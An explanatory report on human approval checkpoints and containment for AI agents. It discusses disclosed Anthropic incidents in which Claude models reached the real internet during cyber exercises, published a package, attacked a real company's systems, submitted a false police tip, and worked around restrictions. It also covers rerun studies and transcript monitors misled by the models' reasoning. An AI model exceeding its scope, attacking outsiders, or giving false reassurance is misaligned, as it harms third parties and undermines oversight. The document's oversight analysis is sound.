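### What a person would have confirmed

Suppose Claude had restated its objective before each run and waited for a reply. The tester would have read something like this invented example:

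> The objective is to break into the fictional company's server and retrieve the flag. The assumption is that this is a simulation with no internet access. Replying "yes" will start the task.

The tester would almost certainly have said yes, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection and the assumption would have looked correct to everyone. The assumption had also come from the people, so the error was shared, like the one about the company's supposedly spare server.

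A more careful confirmation could have helped a little. If the second line had read "assumed, not checked", somebody might have tested the connection, which takes seconds. A blank space after "Not included" might also have reminded the tester to set a scope.

The details of each incident would have been harder to foresee. Mythos 5 got the idea of publishing a package from a document it found inside the exercise, so no plan written beforehand could have mentioned it. The early Opus 4.6 broke its own target by accident. But with Opus 4.7, a tester who looked up the fictional company's name might have found the real company. The research model's target was set to run for only 24 hours, so a matching time limit in the confirmation would have ended the run before the model looked for something else to attack.

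Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to state the scope in every prompt, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement that there is no access is false and gives the model a reason to think that any website it reaches must be fake.

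### When a question would have mattered

Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action and, before its 70th, decided to publish the package. It then spent more than 1,300 actions on getting the package published, so a person had hours to step in. Those actions included looking for an email address, a phone number and money to pay for one.

Requiring approval just before publication, the obvious checkpoint, might not have prevented it. A tester who thought the environment was sealed might have approved "publish this package to PyPI", expecting the package to go to a simulated registry. An alert at action 30 that the agent had connected to an outside address would have been much better, because it would have shown the tester that the environment was not sealed.

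A human reviewer would have had another chance to catch the problem after publication, when Mythos 5 obtained the security company's credentials. The company had no part in the exercise, so a request to use the credentials that named the company would have looked wrong even to a reviewer who had missed every other warning sign.

Opus 4.7 gave much less warning. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it worked on the proper target for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company. It began downloading users' email addresses about 25 actions later, and deleted an account about 70 actions after that. A person approving every command would have seen about 1,800 harmless ones before the important one, and approval fatigue would probably have set in long before then. If only a new outside address had triggered a pause, the reviewer wouldn't already have been tired of answering requests.

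At action 486, the research model found that its target was down. It then reasoned for roughly 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) about whether the internet it could see was real, and concluded that it was a replica. Somebody at Irregular could have checked the connection and told the model that the internet was real. The next good point for a human check was before the model used passwords and access tokens it had found to enter another company's system.

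The early Opus 4.6 recognised that it could no longer reach its target and tried to end the task with a command meant for that purpose, but the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried to give up seven more times before the run ended. A person watching, or a working stop command, would probably have prevented the whole incident.

### From operational failure to biased reasoning

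In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). The company argued that the models had false beliefs about their situation and had done what the exercise asked. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, its most recent at the time, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

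By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and partly to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

The researchers gave separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the preceding conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified such signs in only 1% of its actions.

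The researchers also reran the model from particular points in the transcripts after editing what it could see. At the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, they added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

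Telling Claude bluntly that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it first looked, because when the researchers reran the model from the point where it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The reruns covered only a short stretch of the run, so it might still have stopped later.

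The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts more weight on the false premise and argues that the cause was not a model deciding to break out. That fairly describes how the runs reached the internet, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 kept going after so much contrary evidence, or why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had recognised as real.

These experiments have weaknesses. Other language models graded most of the answers, and in the longer reruns a model also simulated the tool results. Each rerun started partway through a session, so the agent could see its earlier behaviour and may have continued the pattern. The comparisons between edited and unedited versions are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

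### Asking the agent and telling it

The reruns are also useful for designing checkpoints, because the researchers interrupted the models with questions. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero by the time the model published the package. An operator who checked in late would have received a confident but false reassurance.

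When the model admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

Opus 4.7 answered more accurately when the question was specific. When asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had granted this authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover one. It questioned ownership or authorisation unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns.

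Evidence about authorisation also changed what Opus 4.7 did, while evidence that the company was real made almost no difference.

| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
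| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

This is a reason for the company with twelve web servers to state in the agent's instructions who owns each site. Telling the agent that "the careers page belongs to a recruitment firm that has not authorised this work" should have more effect than telling it that "the careers page is a live site".

But the timing of a message about scope also matters. The researchers told Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied how long before a harmful action they told it.

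| When the scope reminder arrived | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. If a reminder loses more than half its effect within three turns, a scope that the operator confirmed ten hours earlier may have little effect. The comparison isn't exact, because these reminders interrupted a model that was already heading towards harm, and a scope stated at the start might have prevented that.

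Stating the scope at the start worked in Yang and colleagues' coding tasks, but those were ordinary jobs that the agents could finish without exceeding it. Three of the four incidents began after the model had lost its target or failed to find the flag there, and Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise in the fourth had a proper solution. An agent seems much more likely to stay within a written scope when it can succeed that way. An operator could therefore have the software repeat the scope whenever the agent gets stuck, as well as before any restart or deletion.

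Letting the agent end the task may work even better. In one experiment, the researchers told the research model that it could stop without penalty if its environment had failed. It stopped every time, within four turns of finding that its target was down. The line "I'll stop and report if" in the detailed confirmation for the web servers has the same purpose, but the stop command has to work.

### How often newer models do the same

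To measure the behaviour across more models, Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution was outside the stated scope, and counted severely harmful actions, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31%, and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

These rates are probably higher than an ordinary job would produce. Another model was running the simulation and trying to provoke bad behaviour. The tested models also took severely harmful actions only when they had written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. Nobody knows how often they would take such actions on a real network if they wrongly concluded that it was fake.

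A further test was closer to the work on the company's web servers. It set tasks in software engineering, data work and system administration that an agent couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted this in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 almost never. Pushing past a boundary to finish a job clearly isn't limited to hacking exercises. Anthropic thinks the worst behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything, and that may be true of attacks on strangers.

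Newer models weren't better at every point either. When the researchers put various models in the research model's position just before it attacked neighbouring systems, Opus 5 hardly ever held back, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time.

### Which monitors would have caught them

Anthropic ran several automated monitors over the transcripts of the three incidents it had disclosed in July. It had not used these monitors during the original runs.

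| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers on released models | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto mode in Claude Code | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | Would probably have missed it (about 1% of actions flagged) | Would have flagged it (about 50%) | Would have flagged it, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

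The cyber classifiers got a perfect score and are good at detecting hacking, but this test doesn't show whether they can distinguish authorised targets from unauthorised ones. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so they would have stopped the test before it began. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged many actions taken before any contact with the internet.

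Auto mode would probably have prevented the harm in two of the three incidents. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after being blocked. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. The research model's work looked so much like a normal exercise that auto mode would have let nearly all of it through, perhaps because auto mode had been instructed not to block intended exercise activities. A reviewer who shares the agent's false beliefs about the situation can make the same mistake.

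The monitor that reads transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated and therefore harmless. When the researchers removed this reasoning and left the messages, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Human approvers can be misled in the same way, so a request should show them what the agent is about to do and to whose system, and they should treat the agent's explanation as a claim they still have to check.

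Since the incidents, Anthropic has added a monitor to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. The monitor then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that it reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. This is encouraging, but Anthropic designed the monitor with these incidents in mind, so new kinds of incident will be a harder test.

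### The outside investigation

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models caused the harm. The company has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers could use internal systems much as employees do.

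METR does not appear to have published any findings about the incidents by early December 2026. In October it published a related review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed part of a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. The reviewers worked only from that report and call their review relatively lightweight, so it doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's account of the four incidents.

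### A false tip to the police

Anthropic disclosed more cases in October, this time including some from its own everyday use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four incidents and describes their real-world impact as minimal.

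The best-known case happened on 18 July. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

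A person asked to approve this objective would have seen something like "try out example tasks on random web pages", which sounds harmless. They could not have objected to the police site, because the software had not yet picked it. A request to approve the action itself, reading "submit a tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police", would have been very hard to misunderstand, and even someone tired of prompts would probably have noticed the word "murder".

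The checkpoint could also have covered only form submissions. An agent can read thousands of pages without changing anything on them, so this rule would have caught this case with far fewer interruptions than one that covered reading too. It would need some exceptions, since searching a website also submits a form.

In another case Fortune mentions, Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. A stopping point that depends on the agent to stop itself can fail in this way.

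Anthropic classes most of the October cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The four earlier incidents were similar in many ways. An obstacle is therefore a better reason to stop the agent and ask a human than a long running time. The software can detect some obstacles without the agent's help, such as a refused login, a payment page or a target that no longer responds.

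Anthropic is also changing its training to make this behaviour less likely. It had prepared some training tasks for Mythos 5 that rewarded the model for accepting that a job was impossible, but left them out of the version it chose, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy. An agent that gives up at every obstacle isn't much use to people who need servers repaired, but Anthropic now regards leaving the tasks out as a mistake.

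### Would isolation have been enough?

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. That is almost certainly right, so human approval was not needed to prevent them. Isolation would also have taken far less work than approval. The Mythos 5 run contained 1,881 actions, and a person approving each of them would have worked from the same false premise as the model throughout.

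Isolation should come first for a test that doesn't need the internet, but the testers thought they already had it. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the exercise has a solution, and have the model try to escape in advance under close human supervision. Under this arrangement, a person checks that the network is isolated instead of approving the agent's plan.

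In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Since even a sealed environment can fail, any checkpoint needs enforcement outside the agent.

Some tests also need an internet connection. In the exercise described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Better isolation could have prevented this, but it would have changed the test. The institute no longer enables internet access by default, and Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

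A company can't make the same choice for maintenance work, because an agent has to reach the web servers to repair them. The company can still isolate the agent from everything else. A firewall that allows only the eight listed addresses and the official source of updates would block the kinds of outside contact that led to all four incidents. The firewall wouldn't stop the agent from restarting the server that customers are using to pay, since that address is on the list. Approval is more useful for actions like this, which the agent is able to take but which might be wrong.

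The firewall can also trigger a human review. If the agent tries to contact an unlisted address, the firewall can block the attempt, pause the run and alert the operator, who decides what to do. In a sealed exercise, a single alert would show that something was wrong, but a live network would probably also produce some false alarms.

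## Network defence and repair without waiting for a person

A maintenance agent that trips a firewall alert can usually wait for the operator. Waiting does more harm when an intruder is already inside the network, because the attack continues until someone responds. Network defence is therefore the strongest case for unattended operation, and many companies already let software disconnect machines or disable accounts without human approval.

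### How fast intruders spread

Security companies measure "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intruders in 2025 at 29 minutes. ReliaQuest found an average of 34 minutes among its own customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*. ReliaQuest also reports the average time defenders take to contain an attack.

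| What happened | Time |
|---|---|
| Fastest breakout, CrowdStrike | 27 seconds |
| Fastest breakout, ReliaQuest | 4 minutes |
| Fastest data theft, ReliaQuest | 6 minutes |
| Average breakout, CrowdStrike | 29 minutes |
| Average breakout, ReliaQuest | 34 minutes |
| Average containment with automation, ReliaQuest | 4 minutes |
| Average containment by hand, ReliaQuest | 16 hours |

ReliaQuest sells the automation, so its figure for manual work may be too high. But even if the true average were four hours, the intruder would have about seven times as long as they typically need. The times for intruders and defenders may also start at different moments. Breakout time starts when the intruder gets in, but defenders can't respond until something raises an alert, so a four-minute containment can still come too late.

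Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* reports that the median time for one criminal group to hand its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The handoff is faster because the group that breaks in increasingly installs the other group's tools during the initial infection. The figure doesn't measure how quickly intruders move through the network. Still, analysts may no longer have the hours they once had to investigate a minor-looking infection before it turns into ransomware.

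Attackers' use of AI agents may shorten these times further. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*, describes an attack that CrowdStrike traced at an Argentine healthcare organisation. The attacker's agent tried another route 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked it. Within another 17 minutes, it had copied five scrambled passwords from the server that controls the organisation's accounts. Nicole (2026) reports in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* that CrowdStrike tracked 26 agent-run attacks in 30 days.

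Rapid7, however, finds that people still run most of the attacks it tracks, and Sophos' *Nowhere, man* argues that AI has not fundamentally changed practical defence. They may well be right, but the case for fast containment doesn't depend on attackers using AI. An intruder who takes the average 29 minutes is already much faster than a security team that starts work in the morning.

### How Microsoft Defender contains an intrusion

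Microsoft Defender, a widely used security product, includes a feature called automatic attack disruption. It combines related signals from machines, accounts, email and applications into a single incident. It identifies which machines and accounts the attacker is using and contains them if the evidence is strong enough.

Microsoft lists only a few actions that the feature can take. It can block a suspicious machine's communication with others, isolate a machine from nearly all network traffic, suspend an account, or stop an account from reaching protected machines. The models behind it, which include neural networks and small language models, assess whether an attack is happening and select from a fixed list rather than inventing new steps as an agent would.

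Microsoft gives an example from QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. An employee had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more software from the attacker. Two detectors raised alerts at the same time. Defender took 102 seconds to link the alerts and choose a response, and had isolated the machine within 128 seconds of the alerts. Nobody at QNET had to do anything. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity on the machine.

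Microsoft sells Defender and chose this case as a success story, and the 128 seconds are counted from the first alert. According to Microsoft's timeline, the file was opened between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker may have had up to 53 minutes before the alert. Defender would also have been too slow to stop the 27-second breakout that CrowdStrike reported.

With an approval step, the isolation would have taken about three minutes instead of two if an analyst had been watching the screen and had answered within a minute. But if the alert had arrived at 02:00 and the first analyst had started work at 08:00, the attacker would have gained six hours, about twelve times the average breakout time. A company with analysts on duty all night therefore has much less reason to give up approval than one without them.

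Staff can reverse an action only if they know it happened. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, the incident page shows a notice and tags each contained machine or account. The same tags appear in incident emails for staff who subscribe to them. Staff can then undo an action by selecting it from a list of past actions. Isolation also ends automatically after a set time. This limits the harm from a mistake, but if nobody has cleaned the machine by then, it could rejoin the network with the attacker's software still on it.

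### What 99% precision leaves out

Microsoft says it keeps the precision of its containment detectors at 99% or higher, based on real use. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, so if Defender contained 1,000 machines at 99% precision, about ten of those containments would be false alarms. Precision doesn't account for missed attacks, so software that acted only on the most obvious ones could reach 99% and still miss most intrusions.

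The harm from those ten mistakes depends on which machines were affected. An employee whose laptop is isolated may lose a morning's work, but isolating the server that takes the web shop's payments would stop every sale. Microsoft currently supports automatic isolation only on workstations. This avoids the worst of the problem, but it means the QNET result provides little evidence about how automatic isolation would work on servers. Microsoft acknowledges that responders can't turn off the servers that manage a company's accounts without putting the business at risk.

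Containment also doesn't remove an intruder. In a 2025 attack on a public-sector organisation, Defender blocked an administrator's account that the attacker was using. The attacker had already stolen many other passwords, came back weeks later and got into at least 14 servers. As Defender blocked more accounts, the attacker switched to others.

Microsoft says the attack slowed after the company turned on a newer feature. The feature restricts accounts whose passwords have probably leaked, before anyone misuses those accounts. This blocks the attacker's next step, but it also restricts people on weaker evidence. An administrator could lose access just for having logged in to a machine that the attacker later broke into.

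### Approving a rule in advance

Companies that use Defender still rely on human approval, but an administrator gives it in advance by approving a rule that the software can then apply without asking about each use. The rule may apply hundreds of times, in situations its author never considered, whereas confirming an objective covers only one run.

In Defender, administrators set a level of automation for each group of machines. Microsoft recommends full automation, but also offers a semi-automatic level and one with no automated response. The name "semi-automatic" is misleading because some repairs wait for approval at that level, but attack disruption does not. Defender can therefore contain a payment server without approval even if an administrator has selected "semi" for that group.

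For the company's twelve web servers, a better rule would spell out the limits. This is an invented example for software that can isolate servers:

When the detector reports with high confidence that an intruder controls a web server, the software should cut off that server from everything except the security tools and do nothing else. It should immediately phone the duty administrator and say that the software isolated the server. It must ask a person before isolating more than two servers in any hour, or any server that has taken a payment in the past hour. It should keep a one-click reconnect available, and after four hours should reconnect the server only if a fresh scan finds nothing.

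The administrator can write this rule during the day, when there is time to ask colleagues about it and test it on a spare machine. At 02:00, they would have to decide the same question half asleep. The exception refers to recent payments rather than a named server because the company's inventory may be out of date.

The limit on numbers matters because actions that look sensible individually can be disastrous together. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that Marcio Enriquez, a security student at the SANS Institute, simulated an attack on a network with 18 accounts. Defender disabled all of them, including the administrator's, and nobody could then use the part of the network that those accounts controlled.

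Each of those actions could be undone, but only from an account that still worked. A real attacker could trigger the same response to lock out the defenders. Microsoft declined to comment on the research. It advises customers to leave the feature on and exclude particular accounts or machines where necessary. Excluding one emergency administrator account would preserve a way back in, but the software wouldn't block an attacker who took over that account. It therefore needs unusually strong protection and should not be used for normal work.

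The last line of the rule comes from another of Enriquez's cases, this one real. In spring 2025, an employee typed their password into a fake website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account and restricted logins on several machines. The security analysts didn't realise Defender had done this, so they mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the company's security leaders. The containment worked, but a clear message about what Defender had done would have prevented the false alarm.

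### A network that repairs itself

Automatic repair has been routine in large networks for years. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider, runs load balancers that spread incoming connections across many servers. A separate program regularly checks the health of the load balancers and the servers. If a machine fails a check, the program removes it from DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses, so that new visitors go to other machines. When the machine passes a later check, the program puts it back.

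This program is nearly ideal for running unattended because its trigger is simple, it has only two actions, and it undoes a removal without anyone having to remember to. If one of several servers behind the company's shop stopped responding at night, customers could keep buying through the others while the administrator slept.

But similar automation caused a major outage on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that maintains the DNS records of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan of which load balancers each address should lead to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply the plans. Two of these copies, here called A and B, interfered with each other:

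1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied one of them.
3. Enactor A, still relying on its original check, replaced B's plan with its own, which was now very old.
4. Enactor B started its normal clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use.

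The deletion left DynamoDB's main address in that region pointing to no servers. It also left the records in a state that stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so the software couldn't repair the error.

Engineers found the source after 50 minutes and restored the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes. Other services took much longer to recover, and AWS says the event ended about 14 and a half hours after it began. The program that manages AWS's physical servers had accumulated more work than it could finish. Engineers had no established procedure for this, so they tried several remedies before slowing the incoming work and restarting some of the machines.

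The load balancers' self-repair then made the problem worse. AWS was bringing new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so health checks alternated between failing and passing even when the underlying nodes were healthy. The program kept removing nodes and putting them back. Quick reversal gave no protection, because the constant changes added work that slowed the health checks. This slowdown triggered an automatic switch away from entire zones, which removed still more capacity. Engineers fixed the problem by turning off the automatic switch.

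### Whether an approval step would have helped

Requiring a person to approve DNS plans would probably not have prevented the outage. Enactor A's plan was newer when it made its check, so a reviewer would have had good reason to approve it. The fault was caused by the gap between the check and the change. Waiting for approval would have lengthened that gap, so an approval step could have made this kind of failure more common.

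A reviewer would have had a slightly better chance of stopping the deletion, but "delete plans that are many versions old" sounds like harmless housekeeping. The reviewer would have needed to see in the request that the plan was in use and that deleting it would leave the address empty. If the software had been able to detect that, it could have refused the deletion by itself.

The number of changes also makes human approval difficult. Services such as DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, and automation updates them frequently, so people asked to approve every update would soon start approving them without careful review.

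Three fixed rules would have done more: rechecking the plan's age at the moment of the change, never deleting the plan in use, and never publishing an empty address. The first is the same idea as Santos-Grueiro's, which is to check a permission and act on it in a single step. AWS turned off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans.

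A human checkpoint looks more useful for the load balancers, provided it applies only to unusually large changes. Removing one failed node is routine, but removing a large share of the nodes suggests something is wrong with the checks. AWS chose to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed checks cause a switch between zones. Software that reached such a limit could also alert an engineer and wait for approval before removing more. In the outage, customers had connection errors from 05:30, AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 06:52, and engineers didn't turn off automatic switching until 09:36.

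The outage also damaged some of the internal tools that engineers needed for the repair, and they had to fix those before they could go further. Enriquez's locked-out administrator had a similar problem. A company that lets software act alone should keep a way to stop and repair it that doesn't depend on anything the software can break, and should practise using it.

None of this involved an AI agent. The DNS software followed fixed steps that engineers could study and test, and they still missed a rare combination of delays. An agent that chooses new steps each time would be harder to test in advance, so the good record of narrow automation is only weak support for letting a general-purpose agent use the same powers unsupervised.

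### Australia's advice and the levels of autonomy

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for network defenders. Its advice, dated 24 July 2026, came after OpenAI's models escaped a test and reached Hugging Face. It recommends that organisations start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and give agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows. It also says that people should approve high-impact or sensitive actions, and that organisations should be able to halt an agent and, where necessary, reverse its actions.

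Deciding what counts as high-impact is difficult in the middle of an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* limits autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". However, the same list recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a laptop changes its state, but can also be narrow, preapproved and reversible. The two recommendations are compatible if approving the rule in advance counts as human approval. This seems the most sensible reading, since the guidance also calls for AI to run several responses at once "at machine speed".

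The guidance keeps people involved in two other situations. When the evidence is uncertain, the AI should propose a way to contain the attack and a person should review it. A person should also approve destructive or irreversible steps in the recovery, such as restoring a system or returning data to an earlier version. For the web shop, this would let software isolate a server on its own at 02:00, but not restore an older copy of the database. Waiting for an administrator does far less harm at that stage because the intruder is already cut off.

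TM Forum, a telecom industry association, grades networks from level 0, where people run everything manually, to level 5, which is full autonomy. Levels 3 and 4 are conditional and high autonomy. The scale is useful for planning, but one grade for a whole network would hide the differences that matter most here. AWS's DNS software would have scored well for planning and applying changes without help, but its grade would not have shown whether it could delete the plan in use. A company would learn more by setting a level for each action, with a high level for isolating a laptop and a low one for restoring a database.

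## What government guidance and law require

The July advice on cyber defence followed broader guidance on AI agents. On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with two US agencies, CISA and the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies want a person to approve an agent's high-impact actions before the agent takes them. Their guidance is voluntary, and neither the EU's AI Act nor US and UK computer misuse law makes such approval a general duty. Under computer misuse law, an operator's approval is not enough for an agent to enter someone else's system, because permission has to come from whoever controls that system.

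### What the agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that agents should not carry out high-impact actions until a person approves them, and that organisations should add checkpoints wherever a mistake would cause serious harm. Their examples are system resets, network egress (traffic leaving a network) and the deletion of critical records. If an agent requests the deletion of logs or audit records, the software should hold the request until a person has reviewed and approved it. For other actions, organisations should classify each by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, then choose safeguards to match.

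Confirming an agent's objective fits into this scheme but doesn't satisfy it alone. The agencies recommend clear, limited objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules, much like the detailed confirmation for the web servers. They also suggest comparing an agent's current objective with an approved version to detect drift, and a saved confirmation could serve as that version. But they also want approval for particular actions. They warn that if software checks permissions only when an agent starts, an attacker can later exploit the outdated "allow" decision.

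Another, much stricter recommendation is that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". This is hard to reconcile with advice on approving high-impact actions. The two are consistent if an agent starts with low-risk work and needs a person's approval to go further, and the agencies do say that such an agent should not be able to move into riskier activities on its own. On the web servers, the agent could list the outdated software unattended, then wait for approval before repairing any of it. An organisation that read the recommendation more strictly might not use the agent on the shop at all.

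### The guidance applied to the web servers

The agencies' categories settle some of the steps in the web-server job, but leave the company to work out most of them.

| Step | Does it need approval under the guidance? | What the company still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Read a version number | Probably not | Whether an ordinary request counts as network egress |
| Scan for open services and flaws | Unclear | How likely the scan is to crash an old machine |
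| Log in and list the software | Unclear | Whether the account can reach passwords or customer data |
| Test whether a flaw works | Probably, as a high-impact action | Whether a test on a copy of the server needs approval too |
| Install an update | Depends on the update | Whether staff could put the old version back |
| Edit the settings | Depends on the setting | Which settings could expose a site or destroy records |
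| Restart the server | Yes, if "system resets" includes restarts | Whether an archived site needs the same care as the shop |
| Delete old files | Yes for critical records, and always for logs | Which files are critical |

The rule on logs is the clearest because it specifies both the action and how the software should respond. It would have stopped the fictional insider in the agencies' example, who asked an update agent to "clean up the firewall logs". The agencies also suggest giving agents no write access to logs, which would leave nothing to approve. The rule still has a gap, because many servers delete old logs automatically. An agent that cut the retention period from ninety days to one would destroy most of the logs without asking to delete any. The company should treat that setting as part of the logs.

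Customers' invoices are clearly "critical records", but if they are in a folder called "archive-2019", someone has to check what it contains before applying the category. "System resets" is ambiguous because it could mean an ordinary restart, which interrupts visitors for a minute, or wiping a machine back to its original state, which may destroy everything on the server. Since the agencies are worried about serious mistakes, it makes sense to include restarts of the shop, but restarting an archived site that nobody visits is hardly a high-impact action.

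The company therefore can't classify commands by name alone. A useful classification has to include the target and the time.

Likelihood is the hardest of the agencies' three criteria to apply. An administrator can usually estimate how much damage a failed update would do and check whether a backup exists. Estimating how often the agent will choose the wrong update requires good tests, and the agencies warn that weaknesses in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible". Sorting actions mainly by impact and reversibility would be safer until a company has a record of its own agent's mistakes.

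### How much "network egress" covers

Taken literally, network egress includes almost everything an internet-facing agent does. A web server sends traffic out of its network whenever it answers a visitor, and the agent does so whenever it requests an update from the official source. If the agent's language model runs on a provider's computers, the scaffolding also has to send data out before the model can propose a command. A job with 360 commands could need 360 approvals just to let the model propose them.

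The agencies can't have meant that, but they don't define a narrower category. One option is to require approval only when the agent tries to reach a destination the operator hasn't already approved. The company could approve the model provider and the update source once, and have its firewall hold any other connection for approval. This would catch an agent that connects to a stranger's server, as in the incidents Anthropic disclosed.

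It wouldn't catch everything, because an approved destination may accept uploads as well as downloads. In one of those incidents, Claude Mythos 5 did its damage by publishing a package on PyPI, a registry many agents have good reason to download from. A better rule for the web servers would let the agent download from the update source without asking, but require approval before it publishes anything or sends company data anywhere new. The enforcement software would need to distinguish uploads from downloads, which a simple list of addresses doesn't do.

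### Who decides when to ask

The agencies say that the people who design or operate a system should decide when it needs human approval, and should not delegate that decision to "the agentic AI system". An agent that misjudges an action will probably also misjudge whether the action needs approval. In the gym booking case, an agent that does not identify removing a stranger from a waiting list as a problem will also have no reason to ask about it.

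The rule's meaning is less clear for an automated reviewer such as Claude Code's auto mode, where in practice a model decides when a person sees a request. Auto mode allows most actions without involving anyone and returns to the user after it has blocked several.

On a strict reading, this breaks the rule. The agencies define an agentic AI system as one or more agents together with their tools, data, memory and planning, so a reviewing model inside the same product is arguably part of the system. Their advice on stakes supports this reading, because they recommend approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, but both agreement among the agents and a person's approval for high-stakes ones. An automated reviewer's approval would therefore not replace a person's for restarting the payment server, however good the reviewer is.

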